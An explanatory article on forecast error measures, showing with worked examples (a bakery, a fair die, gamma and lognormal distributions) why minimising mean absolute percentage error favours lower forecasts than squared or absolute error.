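# Why minimising mean absolute percentage error gives different forecasts from minimising squared or absolute error

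## Point forecasts and the measures used to score them

Forecasters usually score their forecasts with an error measure, a formula that combines the gaps between forecasts and outcomes into one number. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is popular in business, expresses the size of each gap as a percentage of the outcome and averages the percentages. The main alternatives are the mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared gaps, and the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the sizes of the gaps.

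The choice of error measure affects the forecasts themselves. A forecaster who minimises MAPE will usually issue lower forecasts than one who minimises squared or absolute error, even if both hold the same beliefs about the future.

### One number for an uncertain outcome

Suppose a bakery manager thinks there is a 30% chance of 10 wedding cake orders next month, a 25% chance of 20, a 25% chance of 40 and a 20% chance of 100. (A realistic list would include the values in between, but four outcomes keep the arithmetic short.) This list is a predictive distribution, the probabilities a forecaster assigns to all possible values of the actual, which is the value that ends up occurring. A point forecast replaces the whole list with one number.

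A point forecast of 38 orders leaves out the one-in-five chance of 100, and scoring the forecast later doesn't recover that information. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that the standard measures for point forecasts convey nothing about uncertainty. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting holds that forecasts of an uncertain future should be probabilistic. But in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), he also accepts that many situations call for a single value, whether because of a decision, a reporting rule or tradition. The bakery, for example, has to decide how much flour to buy.

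A forecaster with a full distribution for the outcome must still choose which single number to report. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who noticed that people usually ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without defining "best". Some forecasters may report the mean of their distribution, others the median (the value the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below), and others a higher or lower number that suits their own purposes. Comparing these answers on an error measure that nobody mentioned beforehand is a poor way to judge who knows more. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which summary of the distribution to report or which loss function will be used to score them.

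A loss function, which Gneiting calls a scoring function, is a rule that turns a forecast x and an actual y into a penalty. One example is the absolute error, |x − y|, the size of the miss regardless of direction. The forecaster must choose x before knowing y, so the relevant quantity is the expected loss, which is the penalty for each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. If the bakery forecasts 20 orders, the possible misses are 10, 0, 20 and 80, and the expected absolute error is 3 + 0 + 5 + 16 = 24. For a forecast of 30 it is 25, so 20 is the better forecast under this loss. The best forecast is the x with the smallest expected loss, and it can differ between loss functions.

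### Squared, absolute and percentage error

Over n forecasts, the three measures are:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

MAE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

MAPE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / yᵢ

The term inside the last sum is the absolute percentage error (APE). It divides by y, so the actual value must be positive, and forecasters normally quote it as a percentage. Here are all three for a shop that sells four products.

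| Product | Actual y | Forecast x | x − y | Squared error | Absolute error | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | +5 | 25 | 5 | 50% |
| B | 50 | 40 | −10 | 100 | 10 | 20% |
| C | 100 | 110 | +10 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| D | 200 | 180 | −20 | 400 | 20 | 10% |
| Average | | | −3.75 | MSE = 156.25 | MAE = 11.25 | MAPE = 22.5% |

The MSE is in squared units, which most people find hard to interpret, so analysts often take its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE). Here the RMSE is 12.5 units.

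Each product's share of the total error depends on the measure. Product D, the biggest seller, accounts for 64% of the total squared error, 44% of the total absolute error and only 11% of the total percentage error. For product A, the smallest seller, the corresponding shares are 4%, 11% and 56%. A manager who wants to improve the MSE should work on D, while one whose bonus depends on MAPE should work on A, where a miss of five units adds more to the total percentage error than all the other misses combined.

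The average of the x − y column is the bias, which is negative when forecasts are too low on average and positive when they are too high. (Some forecasters subtract the other way round and get the opposite sign.) A biased forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A flat forecast of 11 has no bias but misses by one unit every month, so its MAE is 1. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is biased, because it is half a unit low every month, but its MAE is only 0.5.

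The biased forecast also has the lower MSE at this point, 0.25 against 1. If a single actual changes from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the biased forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but the flat forecast now has the lower MSE, 9 against 11.25. Squaring gives the one large miss so much weight that it counts for more than the nine months in which the biased forecast was closer.

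### Fitting a model and choosing between models

Loss functions enter forecasting at two stages, and it is easy to blur them.

At the fitting stage, software sets a model's parameters. In exponential smoothing, a standard method for sales data, a parameter fixes how far the forecast moves towards each new observation. The software tries different values on the sales history and keeps the one with the smallest average loss. At the selection stage, the analyst compares the finished models' forecasts on new data and picks one model. The main rule of evaluation in *Operational Research* (2023), a broad review of the field, is that these data must play no part in the fitting, because otherwise the most complicated model tends to score best by fitting the past too closely. The review also describes mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) as very popular in practice.

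An analyst can fit forecasting models with one loss and choose between them with another. Plenty of software fits by squared error whatever measure the company reports afterwards. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports that researchers have argued for using the same loss at both stages, and tests whether doing so makes a difference. The loss used for fitting changes the forecasts a model produces, while the loss used for selection only changes which model is chosen.

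The measure can matter a good deal even when it is used only to select a method. Suppose a second method had forecast 11, 45, 90 and 160 for the four products in the table. Its MAPE is 12.5% against the first method's 22.5%, so an analyst who selects by MAPE would adopt it. But its MAE is 14 against 11.25, and its MSE is 431.5 against 156.25, both worse. Its bias is −13.5, and a shop that ordered stock by its forecasts would run short of three of the four products.

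Changing the error measure can also change which method ranks first in a published study. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated series. On one type of series, the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season in the previous cycle, had the lowest MAPE, at 2.360. AutoARIMA, an automated statistical model, came third with 2.862. When the same forecasts were scored with a measure that divides errors by those of a simple benchmark on past data, AutoARIMA came first at every series length from 48 observations up.

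### Why percentages attract users

An MAE of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30. The figure means little without the sales volume, and a company with thousands of products cannot judge each error against that product's sales. Averaging the raw errors across products is worse, because the large sellers dominate the average and a method can score well overall while failing on most products. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against your better judgment?*, a study of how companies forecast, describe MAPE as a measure designed to overcome this problem.

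Dividing by the actual value also removes the units. An error gives the same percentage whether it is measured in kilograms or tonnes, and a sales team in Warsaw can compare its percentage with a Chicago team's without an exchange rate. The benchmarking organisation APQC relies on this property. Its *Percentage error for the total sales forecast* defines the benchmark as the absolute gap between projected and actual sales, divided by actual sales and multiplied by 100.

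MAPE is also easy to explain. "We were off by 20% on average" needs no further explanation in a meeting, whereas a mean squared error of 156.25 does. Tichy (2023) argues in *Time to Retire the MAPE* that the measure should be abandoned, but attributes its survival largely to the fact that managers and executives understand it. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) uses MAPE as its main criterion for choosing models because it expresses the error as a share of the price and is easy to communicate to business stakeholders.

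Gneiting adds a simpler explanation for the habit, which is that businesses mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, and these can't be negative. Percentage errors make no sense for temperatures in Celsius, but they usually do for sales, unless sales are close to zero.

### Which measures forecasters use

Gneiting gathered four surveys of businesses and organisations. The table gives the percentage of respondents who named each type of error, by the survey's year of publication.

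| Survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

The use of percentage errors probably did rise between 1982 and 1995, but the size of the rise is doubtful. The figures increase fivefold over that period and then level off, but the surveys behind them did not all ask the same question. The 9% comes from Carbone and Armstrong (1982), in *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*, who asked people at a symposium in Quebec City to write down the criteria they felt forecasters *should* use. The question was open, and 12 of the 75 practitioners did not mention accuracy at all. Twenty named the mean squared error, 14 the MAE and seven the MAPE. Fildes and Goodwin, whose survey supplies the 2007 row, instead asked which of several specified measures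 people did use. A list of measures will collect more mentions than an open question.

Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, compares the same four surveys and advises readers to treat them as qualitative trends, because the methods and respondents varied so much. For example, his table gives MAPE 15% for 1982, where Gneiting has 9%. The figures differ because 15% is the share among practitioners and academics together (22 of 145).

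The 2007 survey covered 120 forecasters, most of whom Fildes and Goodwin met at practitioner conferences in the United States. The two researchers suspected that these forecasters knew more about good practice than the average company forecaster. Even so, a quarter of respondents indicated no error measure, and only 27.5% used more than one. The 2006 figures come from a web survey of forecasting executives, *The evolution of sales forecasting management* (2006), and the 1995 figures from an earlier survey by Mentzer and Kahn.

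Academics, by contrast, mostly used squared error. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology, and found 208 papers that scored forecasts by an average error. Of these, 177 used squared error, 51 absolute error and 17 absolute percentage error (some used more than one). Thirteen of the 17 appeared in the two specialist forecasting journals, the ones closest to business. Meteorologists rarely used percentage error.

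The later evidence is patchier. In a 2012 survey of supply-chain and demand planners, 52% used a volume-weighted variant of MAPE, which divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the actuals. Gilliland (2012), in *More on forecasting benchmarks*, doubted that the error rates such respondents report could be averaged, since MAPE and its weighted variant can give very different results on the same data. Another survey of that period, the Lancaster Centre for Forecasting's *Supply Chain Forecasting*, asked 200 manufacturers to state their error as MAPE. Fifty-nine gave no figure at any horizon, and some of the rest seem to have reported their accuracy instead of their error, which suggests that percentages are easier to misreport than their supporters suppose.

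*Systematic Mapping Study of Sales Forecasting* (2024) reviewed 516 research articles from 2013 to 2023 and found the MAE in 113, the RMSE in 89 and the MSE in 70. It also describes MAPE as widely used. Current use by companies is less certain. Tichy and the *Operational Research* review both judged in 2023 that MAPE was still popular in practice, but neither based this on a new survey.

### Three analysts and one distribution

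The bakery has a 30% chance of 10 orders, a 25% chance of 20, a 25% chance of 40 and a 20% chance of 100. Suppose three analysts accept these probabilities, and each chooses the point forecast with the smallest expected loss under a different loss function. The analyst who minimises squared error forecasts 38 orders, the one who minimises absolute error forecasts 20, and the one who minimises absolute percentage error forecasts 10. All three calculations are correct and use the same information, so the forecasts differ only because the loss functions do.

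## The forecast that minimises each measure

The bakery's three forecasts of 38, 20 and 10 orders summarise the same distribution in different ways. Its mean is 38 and its median is 20. The forecast of 10 is the median of an altered version of the distribution, in which small outcomes have more weight than their original probabilities.

All three results take only a few lines to derive.

### Squared error and the mean

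Let Y stand for the actual while it is still uncertain, and let m be its mean. The gap between forecast and outcome splits into two parts, x − Y = (x − m) + (m − Y). Squaring both sides and taking expectations gives

E(x − Y)² = (x − m)² + E(Y − m)²

The expected squared error of a forecast x is E[(x − Y)²] = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)E[m − Y] + E[(m − Y)²], where Y is the outcome and m is its mean. The cross term is zero because m − Y averages zero. The last term is the variance of the outcome, which does not depend on x. The term (x − m)² is zero at x = m and positive everywhere else, so the mean is the only forecast that minimises the expected squared error.

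The bakery's distribution has a variance of 1,086, which is the expected squared error of forecasting the mean, 38. Forecasting 20 instead increases the expected squared error by 18² = 324.

The mean depends on the size of every outcome. If the bakery's best case, which has a 20% chance, were 1,000 orders instead of 100 and nothing else changed, the mean would rise from 38 to 218.

### Absolute error and the median

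For absolute error the argument is about balance. Suppose the forecast rises by a small step d. The miss grows by d for every outcome at or below x and shrinks by d for every outcome above it. As long as no outcome lies inside the step, the expected absolute error changes by

d × [P(Y ≤ x) − P(Y > x)]

While more than half of the probability lies above x, the bracket is negative and raising the forecast reduces the expected absolute error. Once more than half lies at or below x, raising the forecast increases the error. The median therefore minimises the expected absolute error.

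In the bakery's case, a forecast between 10 and 20 has 30% of the probability below it and 70% above, so each extra order in the forecast cuts the expected absolute error by 0.4. Between 20 and 40, the split is 55% to 45%, and each extra order adds 0.1. The minimum is therefore at 20, the median. It depends on which side of the forecast each outcome falls, not how far away it is, so a best case of 1,000 orders would leave the minimum at 20.

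### Percentage error and the (−1)-median

A change of one order in the forecast is 10% of an actual of 10 but only 1% of an actual of 100. When the forecast rises by d, the percentage error on an outcome y changes by d/y, so each outcome pulls the forecast toward itself with a strength of p/y, where p is the outcome's probability. The pulls for the bakery are as follows.

| Outcome y | Probability p | p / y | Share of total pull |
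|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 0.03000 | 59.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.01250 | 24.6% |
| 40 | 25% | 0.00625 | 12.3% |
| 100 | 20% | 0.00200 | 3.9% |

The lowest outcome, 10, has more than half of the total weight, so any forecast above 10 has a higher expected percentage error than 10 does. The next table gives the expected loss of the three forecasts under the three measures, and each forecast has the lowest loss under exactly one measure.

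| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected APE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,870 | 28 | 49% |
| 20 | 1,410 | 24 | 59% |
| 38 | 1,086 | 25.8 | 120% |

For a continuous outcome with density f(y), the expected percentage error is

E[|x − Y| / Y] = ∫ |x − y| f(y)/y dy = c ∫ |x − y| g(y) dy

where c = ∫ f(y)/y dy and g(y) = f(y)/(c y). Dividing by c makes g a proper density, with a total probability of one. The last integral is then an ordinary expected absolute error, computed as if Y had density g. Since c is a positive constant that does not depend on x, the best forecast is the median of g. West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, derives the result in this form. It needs a finite c, which rules out some distributions with too much probability close to zero.

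The name of this summary, the (−1)-median, comes from Gneiting, who treats percentage error as one member of a family of losses:

S(x, y) = |1 − (y/x)^β|

Here β can be any number except zero, and β = −1 gives the APE, |1 − x/y|. For any β, the best forecast is the median of the distribution with density proportional to y^β f(y), which Gneiting calls the β-median. This follows because the loss equals y^β × |x^(−β) − y^(−β)|. The factor y^β reweights the outcomes, and the rest is an absolute error on a transformed scale. The transformation either preserves or reverses the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't change which outcome is the median. As β approaches zero, the β-median approaches the ordinary median. When β is positive, as with β = 1, which divides the error by the forecast, the best forecast is at or above the median.

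Gneiting also proves, more generally, that if any loss is multiplied by a weight w(y), the best forecast is the one that minimises the original loss under the distribution with density proportional to w(y) f(y). Squared percentage error, for example, is squared error with the weight 1/y², so its best forecast is the mean of the reweighted distribution, about 13.4 orders for the bakery.

### Why the percentage optimum is never above the median

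Call the median M. Dividing by y multiplies the probability of every outcome at or below M by at least 1/M, and that of every outcome above M by less than 1/M. At least half of the probability was at or below M before this reweighting, so at least half still is afterwards, and the reweighted median cannot be higher than M. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) describes this reweighted median, the (−1)-median, as at most equal to the median "and sometimes much lower".

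The (−1)-median can be higher than the mean. If a product sells 10 units with 95% probability and 1 unit with 5% probability, the mean is 9.55, while the median and the (−1)-median are both 10. But sales figures usually have a long right tail, which puts the mean above the median, and then the (−1)-median is the lowest of the three.

The effect also appears in rankings of real forecasting methods. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compared ways of combining analysts' stock price forecasts. Methods whose estimates always fell below the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, while methods that gave higher estimates did better on relative errors.

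### Eliciting a summary

A loss function elicits a summary of the predictive distribution if forecasting that summary minimises the expected loss for every distribution. Squared error elicits the mean, absolute error elicits the median, and absolute percentage error (APE) elicits the (−1)-median.

Gneiting calls a loss consistent for a summary if reporting that summary never gives a higher expected loss than reporting something else, and strictly consistent if every other report does worse. He calls a summary elicitable if at least one strictly consistent loss exists for it. Conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk, is not elicitable, so no loss function always makes the correct value the single best report. The mean has a whole class of strictly consistent losses, of which squared error is the best known.

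An organiser who has picked a loss knows which summary to ask for. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, would score single-number forecasts. The Hub used absolute error, so teams should report medians. The paper advises caution with MAPE, partly because it encourages point forecasts that are "obscure and difficult to interpret". That seems a fair description of the (−1)-median, which few managers would ask for, though it is no harder to compute than a median.

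A forecaster can also start from the distribution and report a different number for each measure. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) did this with daily sales of supermarket-type items up to 14 days ahead. It reported each model's median when scoring by absolute error and its (−1)-median when scoring by MAPE, so that each model was scored on its optimal forecast for that measure.

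Much forecasting software outputs only a number, not a distribution. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field's methods, holds that the choice of summary still matters, because a distribution is implicit in any forecast. Forecasters should decide which summary they want, then choose the error measure and method to match. Kolassa (2020) states the same principle in the title of a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*.

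### Percentage error on data: a weighted median

Suppose a product sold 20, 25, 40, 50 and 100 units in five weeks. The constant forecast with the lowest MAPE over those weeks is the median of the sales figures weighted by 1/y. The weights are 0.05, 0.04, 0.025, 0.02 and 0.01, or 10, 8, 5, 4 and 2 when multiplied by 200. The weighted median is therefore the ordinary median of a list containing ten copies of 20, eight of 25, five of 40, four of 50 and two of 100. The list has 29 numbers and the fifteenth is 25, so the forecast is 25 units.

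A forecast of 25 has a MAPE of 37.5% on these weeks. The ordinary median, 40, has 48%, and the mean, 47, has 59.9%.

The same equivalence holds when the forecast depends on other variables. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2016) shows that fitting a regression model by MAPE is the same as fitting it by absolute error, also known as median regression, with a weight of 1/|y| on each observation. The actuals are already in the data, so the weights are fixed before fitting starts. Any median regression software that accepts weights can therefore fit a model by MAPE, and for linear models the task becomes a linear programme, which standard solvers handle. The paper also proves that the expected percentage error, wherever it is finite, is a convex function of the forecast with at least one minimum, so an algorithm searching for the best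 forecast can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest.

West points out that the weights are just as useful with simulations. Many forecasting models produce a large sample of possible outcomes instead of a formula for the density. The MAPE-optimal forecast is then the median of that sample, with each outcome y weighted by 1/y.

*Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, fitted one linear model in three ways to 50 observations of a car's speed and stopping distance. To make the columns comparable, the researchers divided the RMSE by the standard deviation of the distances and the MAE by their median.

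| Fitted by | RMSE (scaled) | MAE (scaled) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.585 | 0.322 | 38.4% |
| MAE | 0.601 | 0.313 | 33.0% |
| MAPE | 0.700 | 0.343 | 30.3% |

Each fit has the lowest error on the measure it minimises. Going from the MSE fit to the MAPE fit lowers the MAPE by about eight percentage points and raises the RMSE by a fifth. These are errors on the data used for fitting, so they probably understate the errors on new data, but the experiment was only meant to illustrate the effect of changing the loss. One member of the group used the method to win an electricity consumption forecasting contest scored by MAPE.

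### A fair die

Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, proposed an experiment that anyone can repeat at home. Forecast the roll of a fair six-sided die, always with the same number, and compute the error over many rolls. The exact expected values are:

| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 2.50 | −2.5 |
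| 2 | 52% | 1.83 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 61% | 1.50 | −0.5 |
| 3.5 | 71% | 1.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 1.50 | +0.5 |

The mean roll, 3.5, minimises squared error. Any number from 3 to 4 is a median and minimises the mean absolute error, at 1.5. The best forecast under MAPE is 2, the median when each roll is weighted by its reciprocal. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 add up to 2.45. A roll of 1 has 41% of that total, and rolls of 1 and 2 together have 61%, so the weighted total passes one half at 2.

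With a forecast of 3.5, a roll of 1 gives an error of 250%, which accounts for 59% of the expected MAPE. Lowering the forecast to 2 reduces the error on a roll of 1 to 100%. It increases the errors on rolls of 3 and above, but none of them exceeds 67%. Even a constant forecast of 1, the lowest possible roll, has a lower expected MAPE than the mean. According to the blog of the software company SAS, forecasters who are judged only on MAPE and can do the calculation will forecast too low on purpose, and their company may run short of stock.

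### The gamma distribution

Forecasters often use the gamma distribution for quantities that are always positive and occasionally large. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses the one with shape 2 and scale 1, which has density y e^(−y), mean 2 and median about 1.678.

Dividing the density by y gives e^(−y), the exponential distribution with mean 1. Its median, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, is the forecast that minimises MAPE. The same method works for other gamma distributions, because dividing by y lowers the shape parameter by one, for instance from 4 to 3.

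So the best forecast under MAPE is 0.693, about a third of the mean. The actual value will be higher than this about 85% of the time. The expected MAPE is 69% at this forecast, 105% at the median and 127% at the mean. A forecast of zero has an error of exactly 100% on every outcome, so it also has a lower expected MAPE than the median or the mean.

### The lognormal distribution

An outcome is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A larger σ means greater relative uncertainty. At σ = 0.1, about two-thirds of outcomes lie within roughly 10% of the median. At σ = 1, the same share lies between about 37% and 272% of the median.

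All three optimal forecasts have simple formulas:

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

median = exp(μ)

(−1)-median = exp(μ − σ²)

The median follows directly, because taking logarithms preserves order. For the (−1)-median, write z for ln y, so that the weight 1/y becomes e^(−z). Multiplying the bell curve by this weight and completing the square gives

exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²) × e^(−z) = constant × exp(−(z − (μ − σ²))² / 2σ²)

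The right-hand side is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre, and so its median, at μ − σ². Converting the median back from logarithms gives exp(μ − σ²). The same algebra with e^z in place of e^(−z) gives the mean as the constant factor multiplying the new curve.

The table shows the forecasts for a product with median sales of 100.

| σ | Mean | Median | (−1)-median | Expected MAPE at the mean | Expected MAPE at the (−1)-median |
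|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.5 | 100 | 99.0 | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 113.3 | 100 | 77.9 | 50.5% | 38.3% |
| 1 | 164.9 | 100 | 36.8 | 197% | 68.3% |

At σ = 0.1 the MAPE-optimal forecast is 1.5% below the mean, a difference hardly anyone would notice. At σ = 0.5 it is 31% below, and at σ = 1 it is 78% below. For small σ the gap is roughly 1.5σ² of the mean, so doubling σ roughly quadruples it. The gap starts to be noticeable at the values of σ in West's examples. With a median of 7 and σ = 0.2, the mean, median and MAPE-optimal forecasts are 7.14, 7 and 6.73. With a median of 14 and σ = 0.3, they are 14.64, 14 and 12.80.

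De Myttenaere and colleagues (2016) saw the gap close in a simulation as the noise became smaller relative to the level. They fitted a flexible regression model to 1,000 noisy points around a wavy curve, once by absolute error and once by MAPE, and tested both versions on 1,000 new points. They then repeated this with the curve shifted upwards by different amounts, leaving the noise unchanged. With a shift of 1, the model fitted by MAPE had a test MAPE of 39.5%, against 51.4% for the model fitted by absolute error. With a shift of 2.5, the absolute-error model was slightly ahead, at 10.6% against 11.0%, but that difference may well be due to chance. From a shift of 25 upwards, the two had the same MAPE to two decimal places.

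The lognormal's (−1)-median is also its mode, the point where the density is highest, but the two are not equal in general. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, plots a lognormal series with optimal forecasts of about 4.5 for squared error, 2.5 for absolute error and 1 for MAPE, and describes the MAPE optimum as approximately the mode for skewed distributions. The gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1 is also skewed, but its mode is 1 and its (−1)-median is 0.693.

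### Symmetric distributions

When the predictive distribution is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so the same forecast minimises squared and absolute error. The forecast that minimises MAPE is usually lower, because it is the median after reweighting by 1/y, which gives the lower half of the distribution more weight than the upper half.

Suppose sales are equally likely to take any value between 50 and 150. The mean and the median are both 100, so a forecast of 100 minimises both expected squared error and expected absolute error. The forecast that minimises expected absolute percentage error is the median of the reweighted density, which is proportional to 1/y. This median is the point x where ln(x/50) = ln(150/x), which is the square root of 50 × 150, or 86.6. If sales range from 90 to 110 instead, the same calculation gives 99.5.

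The die is also symmetric, and its optimum falls from 3.5 to 2. But when there are only a few discrete outcomes, the median can still be one of several best forecasts. In an example from de Myttenaere and colleagues (2016), the outcome is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The weights p/y are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so outcome 1 has exactly half of the total weight. Every forecast from 1 to 2, including the median of 2, therefore has the same expected MAPE of 40%. De Myttenaere and colleagues settle such ties by taking the middle of the range, which is 1.5 here.

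### Forecasts that do not add up

A retailer that forecasts each product separately usually expects the forecasts to add up to the forecast for the whole shop. Means always add up this way, but medians usually don't, and the mismatch is worse for (−1)-medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* illustrates this with two products whose sales each follow a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1. The first row of the table adds up the two separate forecasts. The other rows show the best forecast of the total, which depends on how the sales of the two products move together.

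| | Squared error | Absolute error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two separate forecasts | 4 | 3.356 | 1.386 |
| Total, correlation 0.78 | 4 | 3.420 | 1.667 |
| Total, no correlation | 4 | 3.672 | 2.674 |
| Total, correlation −0.66 | 4 | 3.828 | 3.556 |

If the products are uncorrelated, the separate MAPE-optimal forecasts add up to about half of the MAPE-optimal forecast for the total. Highs in one product partly offset lows in the other, so the total is less uncertain relative to its size, and minimising MAPE pulls its forecast down less. A negative correlation strengthens the offsetting, and the MAPE-optimal forecast for the total rises to 3.556, not far below the mean. Requiring forecasts to add up therefore conflicts with minimising MAPE at every level. The paper recommends using squared error to score forecasts that must add up.

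## Four meanings of "asymmetric"

Forecasters who know that MAPE rewards low forecasts usually explain this by calling the measure asymmetric. But they use the word for four different claims, and often switch from one to another within the same argument.

| Claim | Example | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the forecast and the actual changes the APE | Forecast 10 and actual 8 give 25%; forecast 8 and actual 10 give 20% | Yes |
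| For the same actual, a miss above costs more than an equal miss below | For an actual of 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 both cost 10% | No |
| An over-forecast can cost more than any under-forecast | For an actual of 10, a forecast of 0 costs 100% and a forecast of 50 costs 400% | Yes, if forecasts can't be negative |
| The forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is low | For a fair die it is 2, while the average roll is 3.5 | Usually |

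### Swaps and equal misses

*Error measures* gives an example with the numbers 10 and 8. The APE is 25% when the forecast is 10 and the actual value is 8, and 20% when the two are swapped. The error is two units both times, but the APE divides it by the actual value, which changes from 8 to 10. The APE is always larger when the forecast is the higher of the two numbers, by a factor equal to their ratio, which here is 10/8 = 25/20 = 1.25. Swapping the forecast and the actual value doesn't change the squared error or the absolute error.

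This is a property of the formula, but we can learn little from it about how MAPE treats any particular forecast. The swap compares a month in which a shop sold 8 units with a month in which it sold 10, and a forecaster can choose only the forecast.

Once the actual is fixed, the asymmetry disappears. The APE is then the absolute error multiplied by a constant, 1/y, so each extra unit of error adds the same amount whether the forecast is too high or too low. A forecaster who regards doubling and halving as equally bad will still object, because for an actual of 100, a forecast of 200 has an APE of 100% and a forecast of 50 has an APE of only 50%. The absolute error has the same feature (100 units against 50), so the objection isn't specific to percentages.

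### The missing ceiling

Sales forecasts are rarely negative, so the lowest forecast is usually zero, which gives a 100% error for any positive actual value. The percentage error of a forecast above the actual has no upper limit. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, gave this as an example of MAPE's heavier penalty on forecasts above the actual.

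The consultancy STATWORX rejects the argument in a blog post, saying that very large under-forecasts can't happen, so MAPE doesn't underweight them. That is right about the formula. If a forecast of −30 were allowed for an actual of 10, it would have an error of 400%, the same as a forecast of 50. The size of an under-forecast is limited because sales can't fall below zero.

Absolute error also has no upper limit for over-forecasts. If a shop sells 10 units, a low forecast can miss by at most 10, while a high one can miss by any amount. Yet minimising absolute error gives the median. So the lack of a limit on over-forecast errors cannot by itself explain why the MAPE-optimal forecast is below the median.

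Under MAPE, the error of an under-forecast is at most 100% for every actual, while the limit for absolute error grows with the actual. This is why a forecast of zero could beat both the mean and the median in the gamma example.

### Testing the popular explanation

Many accounts nonetheless treat the missing ceiling as the reason for the low forecasts. Kolassa begins with it in an early version of *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, an answer on the statistics site Cross Validated. Kolassa reasons that an under-forecast never contributes more than 100% while an over-forecast can contribute any amount, so a biased forecast may have a lower MAPE than an unbiased one. In 2025, the editor of the practitioner journal Foresight similarly wrote that the harsher penalty on high forecasts introduced a possible incentive to forecast low. *Error measures* also explains the die experiment this way, saying that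 forecasts above 2 often produce errors of more than 100%, which raise the average more than small errors can lower it.

A small example shows that something else is at work. Suppose demand will be either 8 or 12, with equal probability. For a forecast x between the two, the expected MAPE is

½ × (x − 8)/8 + ½ × (12 − x)/12 = x/16 − x/24 = x/48

The constants cancel, leaving an expression that increases with x. The expected MAPE is 16.7% for a forecast of 8, 20.8% for 10 and 25% for 12. Forecasts below 8 do worse than 8, and forecasts above 12 do worse than 12. The best forecast is therefore 8, although the distribution is symmetric with a mean of 10. The lack of an upper limit on percentage errors doesn't cause this, because no forecast from 8 to 12 produces an error above 50%, well short of 100%.

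This happens because MAPE divides each error by the actual value, so the same absolute error counts for more when the actual is small. If demand is equally likely to be 8 or 12, raising the forecast by one unit within that range adds 12.5 percentage points to the error when demand is 8 but removes only 8.3 when demand is 12, so the expected error rises. The division is also why the general solution is the (−1)-median, which weights each outcome by 1/y.

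*Error measures* gives this explanation too, a little before the one about errors over 100%.

An example with only two possible outcomes exaggerates the effect, because the best forecast has to be one of them. If demand could take any value from 8 to 12 with equal probability, the MAPE-optimal forecast would be 9.8, only 2% below the mean. The forecast would still be low, and again no error would exceed 50%.

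One way to measure the effect of having no upper limit on percentage errors is to add one. The next table gives the expected MAPE for forecasts of a die roll, first as usual and then with every error above 100% counted as 100%.

| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected MAPE, errors capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 61% | 44% |
| 3.5 | 71% | 46% |
| 4 | 81% | 48% |

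With the cap, the best forecast for the die rises from 2 to 3. That is still below the mean, but it is one of the die's medians, so the very large errors cause most of the downward pull here. The cap leaves the best forecast at 10 for the bakery, whose orders could be 10, 20, 40 or 100. When demand is 8 or 12, no error is large enough for the cap to reduce.

The possibility of a large percentage error doesn't guarantee a low forecast either. For the product that nearly always sells 10 units but occasionally sells 1, the best forecast under MAPE is 10, which is above the mean, even though the error is 900% when only 1 unit sells.

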